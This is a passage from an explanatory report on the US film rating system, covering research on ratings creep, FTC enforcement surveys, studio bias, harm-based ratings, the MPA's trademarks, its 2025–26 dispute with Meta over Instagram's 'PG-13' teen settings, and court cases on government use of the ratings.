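| *The Dreamers* | 2004 | $2.5 million | $12.8 million |
| *Blue Is the Warmest Color* | 2013 | $2.5 million | $20.4 million |

These totals do not show how much revenue the rating costs a film. Several of these films are in foreign languages, and such films seldom draw large American audiences whatever their rating. More importantly, a distributor that expects a large audience usually cuts the film to an R, so the films that keep an NC-17 are mostly those with the least revenue to lose. *Shame* did well in the cinemas that showed it, taking $361,181 from ten of them in its first weekend, and its distributor said the midnight shows had sold out,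 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sex addict drama ‘Shame’ has solid debut despite NC-17 rating* (2011). The best evidence that an NC-17 reduces revenue is probably that so many distributors cut films to avoid one.

Economists have studied the R rating more closely because there are enough R films to compare. De Vany and Walls (2002), in *Does Hollywood Make Too Many R-Rated Movies?*, estimated how budgets, revenues, returns and profits were distributed among films in each category from G to R. They looked at whole distributions because a few hits bring in much of the money, a pattern called "heavy tails". In their model the variance is infinite, so the average of past films is a poor guide to what the next one will earn. Comparing the chances of a large profit and a large loss makes more sense.

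In that comparison, R films were more likely to lose heavily and less likely to make big profits. De Vany and Walls concluded that studios could improve their odds on both counts by moving money from R films into the other three categories. The Deseret News reported that an early version of the study, in 2000, found R films less than half as likely as PG films to gross $25 million domestically, even though more than half of the previous decade's films were rated R. De Vany and Walls suggested that studios were misled by stars who wanted the prestige of edgy roles. The early version came out just after *Scary Movie*, an R-rated comedy that cost $19 million, had taken $42.5 million in its first weekend. A hit like that helps explain why executives keep making R films, although it doesn't refute a claim about probabilities.

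R films earn less on average than other films, but they also differ from them in many other ways, so the rating itself may not be the cause. In *Why do Movie Studios Produce R-rated Films?*, Goff, Wilson and Zimmer (2015) tried to separate the rating's effect from those other differences. They studied 1,784 films released from 2000 to 2014 that grossed more than $1 million in the United States, excluding NC-17 films. The 736 R films averaged $36.8 million in revenue, compared with about $70 million for the rest, but they also had about half the budget. Revenue per dollar of budget was therefore nearly the same, at roughly $1.27 for R films and $1.22 for the others.

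After adjusting for budget, genre, month of release and a few other traits, Goff and colleagues reported that R films earned about 27% less, though their coefficient of −0.268 on the logarithm of revenue works out nearer 24%. They then looked for something that makes an R more likely without affecting ticket sales in any other way, and chose the presence of sex or nudity. Films with such content were 19 percentage points more likely to get an R. Using only the variation in ratings that this content explained, they got a much smaller coefficient of −0.098, which was not statistically significant.

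Goff and colleagues concluded that an R rating does not itself reduce revenue and that audiences stay away because of what is in the films. Their estimate is too imprecise to support that conclusion. The standard error is 0.306, so the 95% range runs from losing about half the revenue to gaining about two-thirds. The method also assumes that sex and nudity neither attract nor repel audiences, which is hard to believe. R films did receive better reviews, even after similar adjustments, which is a reason to make them that is unrelated to ticket sales.

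In 2001, the commercial research firm MarketCast put the cost of an R higher for particular films. It estimated that *The Mexican* and *Angel Eyes* could have taken up to 40% more in their first weekends as PG-13 films, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Finds R-Ratings Are Costly*. Studio marketing executives replied that the real problem was bad films. Another academic study, *Managerial Objectives, the R-Rating Puzzle and the Production of Violent Films*, found that violent films, and films combining sex with violence, did not earn unusually high returns but brought in more revenue, especially abroad. A studio that cares about total sales could therefore have good reason to accept an R.

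An R rating probably costs some films a good deal of money and others none. Producers clearly find it tolerable, since well over half of the films CARA has rated are R. But they seem to regard an NC-17 as a disaster, because a film with that rating may never reach many of the people who would have paid to see it.

### Do cinemas and shops enforce the ratings?

Submitting a film for a rating does not ensure that cinemas respect the age limit when they sell tickets. After the school shooting at Columbine in April 1999, President Clinton asked the FTC to find out whether the film, music and games industries were advertising violent products to children. The companies voluntarily gave the FTC their marketing plans, and it published its findings in September 2000.

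The FTC examined a non-random sample of 44 films from nine major studios, all rated R by CARA at least partly for violence. The studios had aimed 35 of them at children under 17, and stated this explicitly in the marketing documents for 28 of those. One plan's stated goal was to find "the elusive teen target audience". The studios defended this by pointing out that under-17s may see an R film with a parent. The MPA checked the content of advertisements but had no rules about where they ran.

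Music and games companies did much the same. They marketed all 55 recordings in the study that had a parental advisory label to under-17s, although only 15 of the marketing plans stated this. They also targeted under-17s for 83 of 118 games rated M (Mature, for ages 17 and up). One game's marketing plan gave the target as "Males 17-34 due to M rating (the true target is males 12-34)".

Between May and July 2000, the FTC also sent unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds to try to buy tickets to R films at 395 cinemas, and 46% succeeded. (The figure in the report's summary, just over half, contradicts its table.) Children who tried to buy labelled recordings or M-rated games succeeded 85% of the time.

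The FTC repeated the exercise, for a total of eight surveys from 2000 to the one published in 2013, according to *FTC Survey*, a notice from the Entertainment Merchants Association, a retailers' trade body. The table gives the share of underage shoppers who managed to buy each product in five of these surveys.

| Survey | R film tickets | R-rated DVDs | Unrated DVDs of R films | Labelled music CDs | M-rated games |
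| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | 46% | No data | No data | 85% | 85% |
| 2008 | 35% | About half | About half | About half | 20% |
| 2009 | 28% | 54% | 58% | 72% | 20% |
| 2010–11 | 33% | 38% | 47% | 64% | 13% |
| 2012 | 24% | 30% | 30% | 47% | 13% |

Enforcement improved for every product, and most at games shops. By 2006 they were selling M-rated games to 42% of the young shoppers, and by 2008 to 20% (FTC, 2008). Cinemas enforced ratings better at the start but improved more slowly. Their ticket sales to minors rose between 2009 and 2010–11, but the rise was not statistically significant.

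The differences between companies are also large. In the FTC's 2012 survey, AMC turned away 95% of the children who tried to buy a ticket to an R film. Target refused to sell an M-rated game on all 37 attempts but sold R-rated DVDs to 51% of the children who tried to buy them. Both products were meant for people aged 17 and over, so the gap must come from how the chain handled each one. Cinemark, which would not show an NC-17 film to adults, sold R tickets to 37% of the children who tried in 2010–11, according to the FTC, although that figure comes from only 27 attempts.

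These tests covered only ticket sales. They did not show how many children bought a ticket to a PG-13 film and then walked into an R-rated one. In 2000, only four of the eight largest cinema chains said they might check ages again beyond the box office.

Voluntary action alone probably doesn't explain the improvement either. The theatre owners' association promised photo ID checks in June 1999 at an announcement with President Clinton. The FTC then published results that named individual chains, and it reported to Congress. The FTC thought that self-regulation needed continuing public oversight and real consequences for violations, and the figures are consistent with that view.

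The FTC does not appear to have run another such survey since 2012. The evidence about cinemas is more than a decade old and predates the widespread use of phones to buy tickets. For games, the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), the industry body that rates them, says in *FTC: ESRB Has Most Effective Ratings Enforcement* that it runs its own mystery-shopper audits twice a year. These may be good tests, but the ESRB has an interest in the results that the FTC did not.

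### Films that go straight to streaming

The studios' promise covers only films intended for cinemas. The Motion Picture Association's rules define a cinema release as a run of at least seven consecutive days with paid admission and normal advertising. A member that sends a film straight to a streaming service therefore has no duty to get it rated. If the member also owns the service, it can reach viewers without an independent cinema or shop, and a 90-day exclusion from the rating system would not delay the release.

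An NC-17 also does less damage on a streaming service. Netflix released *Blonde*, a drama about Marilyn Monroe, with that rating in 2022. The Numbers lists no box-office takings for it, but subscribers could watch it at home regardless of Cinemark's policy. A theatrical distributor with the same rating would have had to find cinemas willing to show the film.

Streaming companies still have films rated. Netflix joined the Motion Picture Association (MPA) in 2019, so it has the same duty as the older studios to have its cinema releases rated. Melon Farmers' *Weekly US Ratings from the MPA* (2026) lists a PG-13 rating that CARA gave in March 2026 to *11817*, a horror thriller submitted by Netflix. The listing does not show whether Netflix planned to release the film in cinemas. A company that accepts a rating also takes on obligations for home releases, since the MPA's advertising rules include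 formats for showing ratings in home-release advertisements and trailers.

A service may still want the rating because parents recognise it. In the Motion Picture Association's 2026 survey, 91% of parents said that film ratings helped them make better choices. That result does not show whether those parents would skip an unrated film on a service that offers its own age labels and parental controls. Whether they would matters much more to CARA when no cinema insists on a rating.

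## Do the ratings treat films alike, and do they hold steady over time?

Cinemas, shops and parents act on a film's category without having seen the film, so they rely on the category meaning the same thing every time. Ratings are consistent if two films with similar content, rated in the same year, get the same category. They are stable if a film that got a PG-13 in 1990 would get one today. They fit the evidence on harm if the content they keep from children is the content that harms children. Ratings can meet one of these standards and fail another. CARA could be perfectly consistent each year and still let every category become more violent over the decades, and parents couldn't learn whether film violence harms children by checking the ratings for consistency or stability.

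Most of the research is about stability. Critics use the term "ratings creep" for a gradual rise in the violence, sex or strong language allowed within one category.

### Measuring ratings creep

In 2004 Kimberly Thompson and Fumie Yokota of the Harvard School of Public Health compared CARA's ratings with descriptions of film content from two independent websites, Screen It! and Kids-in-Mind. Their study covered 1,906 films released from 1992 to 2003, according to The Harvard Crimson's *HSPH Finds Movies More Violent*. The table shows where they found increases in content, as reported in Harvard Gazette's *Study finds 'ratings creep'* (2004).

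| Category | Violence | Sex | Profanity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PG | Increase | Increase | None reported |
| PG-13 | Increase | Increase | Increase |
| R | None reported | Increase | Increase |

Thompson concluded that CARA's criteria had become less strict. One weakness is that the people who write for such websites normally know a film's rating and release date. If they also recorded more detail in later years, the scores would rise even if the films stayed the same.

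News coverage of the study emphasized the PG-rated *The Santa Clause* and its G-rated sequel. National Catholic Register's *'Ratings Creep'* objected that the original had several risqué lines and a story about divorce, so its stricter rating was not obviously odd. Thompson's concern with these films was violence, and one pair of films couldn't settle the matter anyway.

Nalkur, Jamieson and Romer (2010), in *The Effectiveness of the Motion Picture Association of America's Rating System*, coded how explicit the sex and violence were in 855 top-grossing films from 1950 to 2006. They found creep only for violence. Explicit violence increased in R films, while films that would once have been rated R increasingly got a PG-13. Both studies found creep for violence, so that finding is clearly safer than the one on sex, where their results differ. The difference may be due to sampling, since one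 study used the biggest hits and the other a much wider range of releases.

### Guns in PG-13 films

The most careful count is of gun violence. *Gun Violence Trends in Movies* (Bushman, Jamieson and colleagues, 2013) used a database of 945 films, a random half of the 30 top-grossing films of each year from 1950 to 2012. Coders divided each film into five-minute segments and marked the violent ones. For films released since 1985, the first full year of PG-13, five more coders reviewed the violent segments and marked those in which a character fired a handheld gun and hit a living target, excluding hunting and target practice.

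These coders did not know a film's rating or year, which removes the main doubt about the website data. They also agreed well with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

They found 783 segments with gun violence. R films averaged 2.15 such segments per hour, with no trend over time. Films rated G or PG averaged 1.26, and their rate fell slightly. PG-13 films started at zero in 1985 and 1986, had caught up with R films by 2009, and were above the R average in 2012.

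The Annenberg Public Policy Center, the University of Pennsylvania institute where most of the team worked, has described this rise inconsistently. It reported more than a tripling in its press release at the time, *More gun violence seen in top-grossing PG-13 movies* (2013), but more than a doubling for the same rise in *Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies Continues to Climb Past R-Rated Films* (2017). Neither multiple means much because the series begins at zero. The comparison for 2012 alone is also shaky, because the sample has only about six PG-13 films and four R films per year. The long trend is much better evidence, and it continued when the researchers added films from 2013 to 2015.

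Over the same period, the share of the 30 top-grossing films rated PG-13 rose from less than a third in 1985–87 to more than half in 2013–15. The share rated R fell from 40% to 23%.

Films in general also seem to have become more violent. Fotouhi, Tohidi and colleagues searched the dialogue of 166,534 films released from 1970 to 2020 for characters talking about killing, according to Penn's Computational Social Science Lab. They counted only active statements, such as "She killed X", and found that violent language had increased. However, a trend across all films can't show whether the raters changed their standards.

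The 2013 press release argued that the gun count shows that they did, because CARA defines PG-13 as a category whose violence stays short of R. But CARA's test for PG-13 is that violence should generally not be both realistic and extreme or persistent, and a count of segments measures only how persistent the shooting is, not how realistic or bloody. *G.I. Joe: Retaliation* (2013) has gun violence in 9 of its 22 segments and could still be well within the rule. Romer, Jamieson and Jamieson themselves acknowledged in *The Continuing Rise of Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies, 1985 to 2015* (2017) that PG-13 films leave out the blood and suffering and more often involve heroes and antiheroes inspired by comic books.

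PG-13 films now contain more shooting than R films but show less of what shooting does to people. Whether this is ratings creep depends on whether bloodless killing is milder than bloody killing. CARA thinks bloodless killing is milder, and its chair told a journalist that comic-book violence is less realistic and "neither graphic nor brutal".

### Studios and independents

The large studios own the trade association that runs CARA, so independents have long suspected that the studios get easier ratings. Waguespack and Sorenson (2011) tested this in *The Ratings Game*. Like Thompson and Yokota, they used Kids-in-Mind to measure content independently of CARA, according to the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2010). Among films with similar content, those distributed by association members got milder ratings than those from independent distributors. Films by better-connected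 producers and directors also got milder ratings.

Even a slight bias in the ratings could be worth a lot of money. PG-13 films earn 76% more than R films on average, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *PG or not PG*, although much of that gap comes from differences between the films, not from the rating. Sorenson speculated that raters might be star-struck or feel pressure to be lenient with famous names.

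The difference could instead come from experience with the rating process. Kids-in-Mind scores sex, violence and language from 0 to 10, so a studio that trims four seconds from a fight might turn an R into a PG-13 without changing the film's score. Large studios and established directors have been through the process many times and know roughly where the line is, so they may be better at stopping just short of it. An independent with a first film would then get a stricter rating for content with the same score, even if the raters showed no favouritism.

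The raters could also make this worse by helping some producers more than others. According to Kirby Dick's documentary *This Film Is Not Yet Rated* (2006), when *South Park: Bigger, Longer & Uncut*, produced by the MPA member Paramount, received an NC-17, the raters told its makers exactly what to change to get an R. The Capital Research Center, an American think tank, repeats this story, along with the complaint that independents get less guidance. The MPAA says that in 2007 it began to publish the senior raters' names and created the post of filmmaker liaison. Every producer is now supposed to hear what would have to change to get a different rating.

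Dick also complained that producers could not cite similar films at an appeal. They now can, within limits. Comparing a film with an earlier one is the most direct way to show that the raters treated the two differently. CARA's raters don't publish reasons beyond the short descriptor, whereas a court would have to explain why it had departed from an earlier decision.

### Sex and violence

Another long-running complaint is that the raters are harder on sex than on violence. Senators John McCain and Joe Lieberman wrote in The New York Times in 1999 that films with very explicit sex get an NC-17 but that few if any comparably violent films do.

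The research partly supports them. Nalkur, Jamieson and Romer found that ratings separated films by explicit sex better than by explicit violence. Only R films had more explicit sex than films from before the rating system, so the other categories had not become more lenient about sex, while PG-13 films contained more and more violence. Thompson and Yokota also found some evidence that the categories were more lenient about violence.

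There is no natural scale for comparing a bare breast with a gunshot. A critic who says the ratings treat one more strictly than it deserves needs a common measure, and the obvious candidates are what parents object to and what harms children.

The raters have a good defence if they are judged by what parents object to. The Motion Picture Association's *American Parents' Views on Movie Ratings* (2026) reports a November 2025 survey in which an average of 59% of parents were very or extremely concerned about each type of sexual content, compared with 45% for each type of violence. Cartoon violence, which concerned only 20% of parents that much, lowers the violence average, but more parents were also concerned about graphic sex scenes (71%) than about graphic violence (49%). The Geena Davis Institute's *Movie Ratings* (2015) reports the same order in a survey ten years earlier.

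Dan Romer, who worked on several of the Annenberg studies, thinks ratings should be based on harm. "We treat sex as R," he said in 2013. "We should treat extreme gun violence as R." Better data on parents' worries would not change his mind, because he isn't asking for ratings that reflect those worries.

### CARA's reply: standards are supposed to move

CARA means its ratings to change as parents' opinions about sex, profanity and violence change, and does not claim that a PG-13 means what it meant in 1985. According to its history, the board's job is to "reflect standards, not set them". CARA tracks parents' opinions through surveys, letters and calls from parents, and the raters' own contacts with other parents at schools and football matches. The Motion Picture Association's rules also require the chair to maintain training material on the standards that most American parents apply.

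Jack Valenti used this argument against Thompson and Yokota in 2004, calling their study "deeply flawed" because it assumed that every decade since the 1920s was the same. In his view, a rating that stayed fixed while parents changed would be faulty. A parent in 2004 wanted to know what other parents in 2004 would think of a film, and the standards of 1992 were no use for that.

This is a good reply to critics who object only that the standards for each category have changed. It also commits CARA to claiming that parents have become more tolerant and that the ratings now match what parents want, both of which can be checked.

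The first is probably true for violence. In the association's 2018 survey, 60% of parents were very or extremely concerned about graphic violence, 11 points more than in 2025. Concern about full nudity and hard drugs hardly changed. Different polling firms ran the surveys, so the comparison is rough. But concern about violence fell even though the 2025 survey included parents of younger children, who tend to worry more.

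The second claim does less well. In 2025 the association asked parents how appropriate various kinds of content were for a PG-13 film.

| Content | Inappropriate for PG-13 | Appropriate for PG-13 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graphic sex scenes | 84% | 16% |
| The F-word | 70% | 29% |
| Brief nudity | 69% | 30% |
| Graphic violence | 65% | 33% |
| Non-graphic sex scenes | 64% | 35% |
| Gun violence | 63% | 36% |
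| War or battle violence | 40% | 58% |
| Action or fantasy violence | 35% | 63% |

CARA's raters seem more lenient than the parents whose views they are supposed to reflect. They normally allow one F-word in a PG-13 film, but most parents say they don't want any. Parents also object to gun violence about as often as to non-graphic sex scenes, yet hit PG-13 films are full of guns.

Survey answers like these depend heavily on wording, though. A shoot-out in a *Star Wars* film counts as gun violence but also as action or fantasy violence, which 63% of parents accept. In the 2018 survey, almost half of parents said graphic sex scenes appeared too often in PG-13 films, although the association says PG-13 films never contain them. Either those parents were remembering other films or they consider some scenes graphic that the raters do not.

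Asking parents about films they have seen avoids some of this. In 2025, 85% of parents said the films they had seen in the past year were rated correctly. Of the 220 who said they had seen one with the wrong rating, 72% thought the rating too soft and 12% too harsh, and violence was the most common reason.

In *Parental Desensitization to Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies*, Romer, Jamieson and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 610 parents of children aged 6 to 17 to watch one of two sets of four 90-second clips of gun violence from popular films. In one set the shooter had a good reason, such as rescuing someone, and in the other the violence was less justified. The researchers edited out any blood and suffering, so that even clips from R films such as *Training Day* looked like PG-13 violence. After each clip, they asked parents for the youngest age at which a child should see the film.

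Parents were more lenient when they thought the shooting justified. Even so, a fairly permissive parent (aged 40, with a 14-year-old, and familiar with the film) put the justified violence at age 15 and the unjustified violence at almost 16. Parents who very often went to the cinema gave lower ages.

Romer and colleagues concluded that a PG-13 may be too lenient for such films, but parents did not ask for an R either, since an R applies up to 17. The parents placed this material between 13 and 17, where the film ratings have no category. Romer's group suggested a finer scale, which seems better than moving all these films to R. A minute and a half of shooting is a poor sample of a two-hour film, although parents who had already seen the films gave only slightly lower ages.

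### Why a rater with no fixed yardstick may drift

A rater who asks what most parents would think can check the answer only against recent films and recent opinions, and both can shift. Even the F-word rule, the closest thing CARA has to a measurable standard, is flexible. *Bully* opened unrated in 2012, and an edited version with three uses of the word later got a PG-13. Tim Winter of the Parents Television Council, a campaign group, complained that raising the limit from one use to three "essentially removes the yardstick altogether".

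One cause of drift may be habituation, or reacting less to something after repeated exposure. In *Parental Desensitization to Violence and Sex in Movies*, Romer, Jamieson and colleagues (2014) showed 1,000 parents six short scenes of violence or sex in random order. After the first clip, parents thought a child should be 16.9 to see a film with such violence, and 17.2 for such sex. By the sixth clip, the ages had fallen to 13.9 and 14.0, in effect a change from an R to something close to a PG-13 within about 20 minutes.

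The minimum age parents considered suitable fell furthest, from 16.6 to 12, among those who had watched 11 or more films in the previous week, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Parents become less sensitive to violence and sex in movies, study finds* (2014). CARA's raters are parents who watch two or three films a day, so they are roughly in that group every week. Romer thought that a rater might lower a film's rating simply because they had seen it before. If so, CARA's practice of viewing several versions of a film would help producers even when their cuts were trivial, although the chair can space out the screenings to prevent this.

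The evidence for habituation is weaker than that first experiment suggests. Romer's group did not see the steep fall again in the 2018 experiment. Parents reported feeling more upset as the clips went on, and grew more permissive only about justified violence. They watched fewer clips and gave lower ages at the start, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But the first experiment's three-year drop in 20 minutes may partly reflect people adjusting their answers to a run of similar questions. Neither experiment included trained raters who discuss each film with colleagues.

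Financial pressure could have the same effect. Producers pay CARA's fees and nearly always want a milder rating, and the largest producers belong to the association that runs CARA. Appeals can only make a rating milder. A producer will therefore complain within days about a rating that is too strict, while a parent may complain some months later about one that is too lenient. Waguespack and Sorenson's results fit this explanation but don't prove it, since the studios' greater experience would produce the same pattern.

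The third cause is that producers learn where the limits are and cut their films to fall just within them, which can happen without any change in the raters. Suppose violence could be scored in points and PG-13 covered films with 50 to 100. If producers ignored the limits, PG-13 films might average 75. Once they learned the upper limit and cut their films to 98 or 99, the average would rise to almost 100, and a study measuring the category's average content would show creep even though the limit had not moved.

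Producers do behave like this. Romer said in a release from the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2018) that filmmakers get a PG-13 and a wider audience by removing the effects of violence. They also have a commercial reason to keep the violence itself. Thompson and Yokota found that PG-13 and R films rated only for violence grossed significantly more than the others. Since most studies of ratings creep measure content within a category, they probably overstate how far the raters' own standards have slipped. A better test would be to give today's raters some obscure films from 1992, without the dates or the old ratings, and see how they rate them.

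The causes can also reinforce each other. If most PG-13 films sit just under the limit, raters come to see them as typical, and a slightly stronger film no longer stands out. Parents watch the same films and may also become more tolerant. CARA's surveys would then accurately measure a tolerance that its ratings had helped to create. Romer's experiments make this feedback plausible, but they lasted minutes, and tolerance may have grown for reasons unrelated to ratings.

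### What a rating based on harm would look like

CARA has never claimed to measure harm. Its critics in medicine think it should, and *A validity test of movie, television, and video game ratings* recommended that the industry revise its ratings with help from doctors and scientists.

For violence, Bushman and colleagues point to a large body of research. They cite a joint statement from 2000 in which six American health organisations said that entertainment violence can make children more aggressive in their attitudes and behaviour, and more than 50 replications of a 1967 experiment in which angry participants gave stronger electric shocks when guns were lying on the table. In a later experiment, children aged 8 to 12 who had seen a film clip with guns were more inclined to handle a real gun and pull the trigger. These are mostly short-term effects on behaviour in a laboratory, and they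 are far from enough to establish how much gun violence a 13-year-old can safely watch. The research also gives little support for treating bloodless violence as safe. Romer's group worries that hiding the consequences makes imitation more likely.

The two approaches differ most clearly on smoking. Thompson and Yokota found smoking in 79% of the films in their database, and CARA had not given it as a reason for a single rating. CARA added smoking as a factor in 2007, but health organisations wanted future films with smoking to be rated R. According to *Government Inaction on Ratings and Government Subsidies to the US Film Industry* (2011), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, recommended an adult rating because studios would then keep tobacco out of any film they wanted teenagers to see. This would use ratings to change films, whereas CARA says its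 ratings only describe them.

CARA did not adopt the automatic R for tobacco use. From 2010 to 2018, tobacco appeared in 25% of Disney's top-grossing PG-13 films, 56% of Sony's and 49% of independent companies', according to *Tobacco Use in Top-Grossing Movies*. Parents seem to agree with CARA. In the 2025 survey, 53% thought an adult using tobacco was appropriate in a PG-13 film, although 71% objected if the user was underage.

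The evidence on harm was disputed. *Four Arguments against the Adult-Rating of Movies with Smoking Scenes* (2011) pointed out that teenagers who see a lot of smoking in films also see a lot of sex, violence and swearing. In one American study, the correlation between exposure to smoking and exposure to this other content was 0.995, so it was impossible to tell which of them, if any, led teenagers to smoke. A rating body that tried to measure harm would have to take a position on such disputes for every kind of content it rated, and revise its categories whenever the research changed.

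## What legal force can a private rating have?

The MPA can sue for trademark infringement when someone misuses its rating labels, such as a distributor that prints "PG-13" on a poster without permission. American governments have tried to give the ratings more force by writing them into criminal law, but courts have usually blocked those laws. People who sued the raters have mostly lost too.

### The right to use the labels

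The five rating symbols are certification marks. An ordinary trademark identifies a firm's own goods, whereas the owner of a certification mark lets other firms put it on products that meet its conditions. Under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, the mark can certify origin, quality or "other characteristics", so it need not mean that a product is good. The PG-13 mark certifies that CARA watched that version of the film and put it in that category. The Motion Picture Association's rules forbid producers to apply the symbols themselves and treat unauthorised use as infringement.

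The owner has duties in return. It must give the Patent and Trademark Office the standards that govern the mark, and a challenger can have the registration cancelled if the owner:

- fails to control how others use the mark;
- makes or sells the kind of goods that it certifies;
- lets firms use the mark for anything other than certification;
- discriminates by refusing to certify a product that meets the standard.

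The MPA makes no films, although its members do. An AI company could not put a certification mark it owned on its own models, so a separate body would have to own the mark.

In 1968 the MPA claimed rights in the G, M and R ratings but left X free for anyone to use. Valenti later explained that a producer who skipped the rating process could apply an X. Antitrust law was probably one reason, since controlling every label might have looked like a way to exclude outsiders. X was respectable enough at first, and *Midnight Cowboy* (1969) won the Oscar for best picture with an X from CARA.

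Pornographers then put the X on films that CARA had never seen, and some advertised theirs as "XXX", which was never a rating. Newspaper readers could not tell whether CARA or the distributor had chosen the letter. According to MTSU's encyclopedia, the X came to signify pornography. The MPA could not stop this because it had no trademark on the X.

In September 1990 the MPA replaced X with NC-17 and registered the new symbol as a certification mark, so only CARA could award it. The first film to carry it was *Henry & June*. Registration stopped filmmakers from giving their own films the rating, as they could with X, but it could not make shops such as Blockbuster stock NC-17 films.

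### Instagram and PG-13

The MPA's most public fight over its marks began on 14 October 2025, when Meta announced that Instagram users under 18 would get a "13+" setting, which they could leave only with a parent's permission. Meta described the setting as "guided by" PG-13 film ratings, according to PetaPixel's *Motion Picture Association Issues Cease and Desist to Meta* (2025). The MPA replied the same day that Meta had not contacted it and that any suggestion of a connection was inaccurate. Two weeks later, it sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter.

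In its cease-and-desist letter to Meta, the MPA argued mainly that Instagram does not restrict content the way CARA rates films. CARA's raters watch whole films, but Instagram's restrictions "appear to rely heavily on artificial intelligence", according to a passage quoted in *Meta hit with cease-and-desist letter over use of ‘PG-13 ratings’* (Ortutay, 2025). The MPA therefore called Meta's description false. It alleged false advertising and trademark dilution, according to *MPA issues cease and desist to Meta after it uses PG-13 rating* (Creative Collaboration, 2025). Dilution means weakening a famous mark, and the owner can claim it without showing that anyone was confused.

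The MPA also feared for its reputation. Its lawyer, Naresh Kilaru, wrote that parents who were unhappy with Meta's automated filter would come to doubt film ratings too (Jacobs and Holtermann, 2026, *How Instagram’s ‘PG-13’ branding for teens unraveled*). In the letter, he cited a 2025 report by researchers who had found sexual content and posts about self-harm while testing Instagram's teen accounts. Meta said the report misrepresented its work.

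Meta answered that it had never claimed the MPA had certified its settings. According to Meta's *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025), it had compared its policies with film criteria and adjusted them after parents submitted more than 3 million ratings of Instagram content. Meta also cited a survey it had commissioned, in which 90% of American parents said the new settings would make it easier to understand what their teenagers were likely to see. That figure may have helped the MPA more than Meta, because it suggested that the borrowed name strongly influenced how parents understood the settings.

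No court decided who was right. Movieguide reported that the MPA's letter cited "conclusive evidence" that the PG-13 mark was valid. But owning a mark does not give the MPA control over every mention of it, just as a garage may truthfully say that it repairs Volvos. Techdirt's *Meta Caves To The MPAA Over Instagram’s Use Of ‘PG-13’* argued that nobody imagined a panel of Hollywood parents rating influencers' videos, and called the dilution claim silly. The MPA's argument about process also looks weak, since a company can follow published criteria without copying the panel that applies them. Its false-advertising claim would have been stronger if the MPA could show that teenagers' feeds contained things no PG-13 film would.

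In December 2025 Meta changed "guided by" to "inspired by movie ratings for ages 13+". Meta and the Motion Picture Association (MPA) met a mediator in February and announced a settlement on 31 March 2026. Meta agreed to "substantially reduce" its references to PG-13 and to carry a disclaimer that the MPA had not rated, endorsed or approved anything on Instagram, according to the MPA's *Meta Agrees to MPA’s Limits on “PG-13” References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026). According to *How Instagram’s ‘PG-13’ Branding for Teens Unraveled* (2026), by the MPA's law firm, Finnegan, Meta agreed to remove the branding altogether, a larger concession than the MPA's own statement describes.

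Meta kept its content policies, and its *Instagram Expands Teen Accounts Inspired by 13+ Content Ratings* (April 2026) still referred to aligning them with "an independent standard that parents are familiar with". The mark had protected the MPA's name, but Meta could keep using the published criteria.

The dispute also covered AI chatbots. In its announcement, Meta said its AI tools should not give teenagers replies that would feel out of place in a film for ages 13 and up, and in its letter the MPA demanded that Meta disassociate its "AI tools" from the ratings. Three days after the announcement, Mosseri and Wang (2025) made the same comparison in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, a post about AI characters. Meta added the disclaimer to that post in April 2026, but the disclaimer mentions only Instagram content, not chatbots. By then Meta had paused teenagers' access to the characters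 worldwide while it built a new version, but teenagers could still use its general AI assistant.

### When governments enforce private ratings

Soon after the rating system began, local governments started using it in their laws. Kenosha, Wisconsin, made it illegal to admit anyone under 18 to a film rated R or X without a parent, guardian or spouse. On 1 July 1970 the Engdahls took their children and three of the children's friends to *Woodstock*, which was rated R. A cinema employee turned the young people away because they had no birth certificates to show who their parents were, and the family sued the city.

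In *Engdahl v. City of Kenosha, Wisconsin*, the federal judge, Reynolds (1970), ordered the city to stop enforcing the ordinance while the case continued. Kenosha said it was only classifying films. Reynolds thought the ordinance was a prior restraint, a control on speech that takes effect before a court has found the speech unlawful. He thought the family would probably win.

He thought the ordinance applied its standards at the wrong stage. It defined nudity and sexual conduct in detail, but a local board used those definitions only if a citizen asked it to reclassify a film. The MPA made the first decision, and the city admitted that it did not know what standards, if any, the MPA used. The citizen also had to start the process, whereas under *Freedman* the censor carries the burden of proof.

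A Pennsylvania law covered cinemas that used an MPA rating to advertise a film as suitable for families or children. The law made it a crime to show such a film with a trailer or anything else that was unsuitable under the MPA's standards. A repeat offender could get two years in prison. The MPA sued Philadelphia's district attorney, Arlen Specter, to stop the state from enforcing the MPA's ratings.

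Kraft (1970), writing for a three-judge court, struck down the law in *Motion Picture Association of America, Inc. v. Specter*. The law never defined "suitable for family or children's viewing", and no MPA category matched the phrase. The MPA could not supply a definition either, because the court found that it had no standards. Its twelve raters graded films according to their individual reactions. A cinema that showed only unrated films could not break the law, which therefore gave cinemas a reason to avoid the ratings it relied on.

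CARA now has written rules and a public guide, so a court could no longer say that it has no standards. But because its ballots are secret, a judge asked to review an R rating would have little to examine.

A city could face legal trouble even if its own raters had no formal power. Milwaukee's nine-member Motion Picture Commission, founded in 1913, reviewed every film booked in the city and could recommend cuts or advise against a showing. No cinema had a legal duty to obey, but the commission's recommendations usually prevailed, according to Shepherd Express. Most of the city's exhibitors sued to stop it from classifying films and starting obscenity cases, in *National Ass'n of Theatre Owners of Wisconsin, Inc. v. Motion Picture Commission* (Reynolds, 1971). The commission dissolved itself after Reynolds, the judge, ruled that its power was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. CARA,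 as a private body, can do much the same because the First Amendment restrains governments, not trade associations.

Schools have had more freedom to use the ratings. In 1994, history teachers at a Kenosha high school wanted to take their classes to *Schindler's List*. The superintendent refused only because the film was rated R and district policy banned all R-rated films. Benjamin Borger, aged 16, collected more than 400 signatures and sued, with a lawyer who had also represented the Engdahls. The case went to the same judge.

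The public body, a school, won this time in *Borger v. Bisciglia* (Reynolds, 1995). The court repeated that a private rating cannot decide whether a film has constitutional protection, but said that a school choosing its own teaching material needs only a reasonable link between its rule and a legitimate educational concern. Keeping violence, nudity and harsh language out of class was such a concern, and an R rating was a reasonable sign of such content, so the school did not have to watch the film first.

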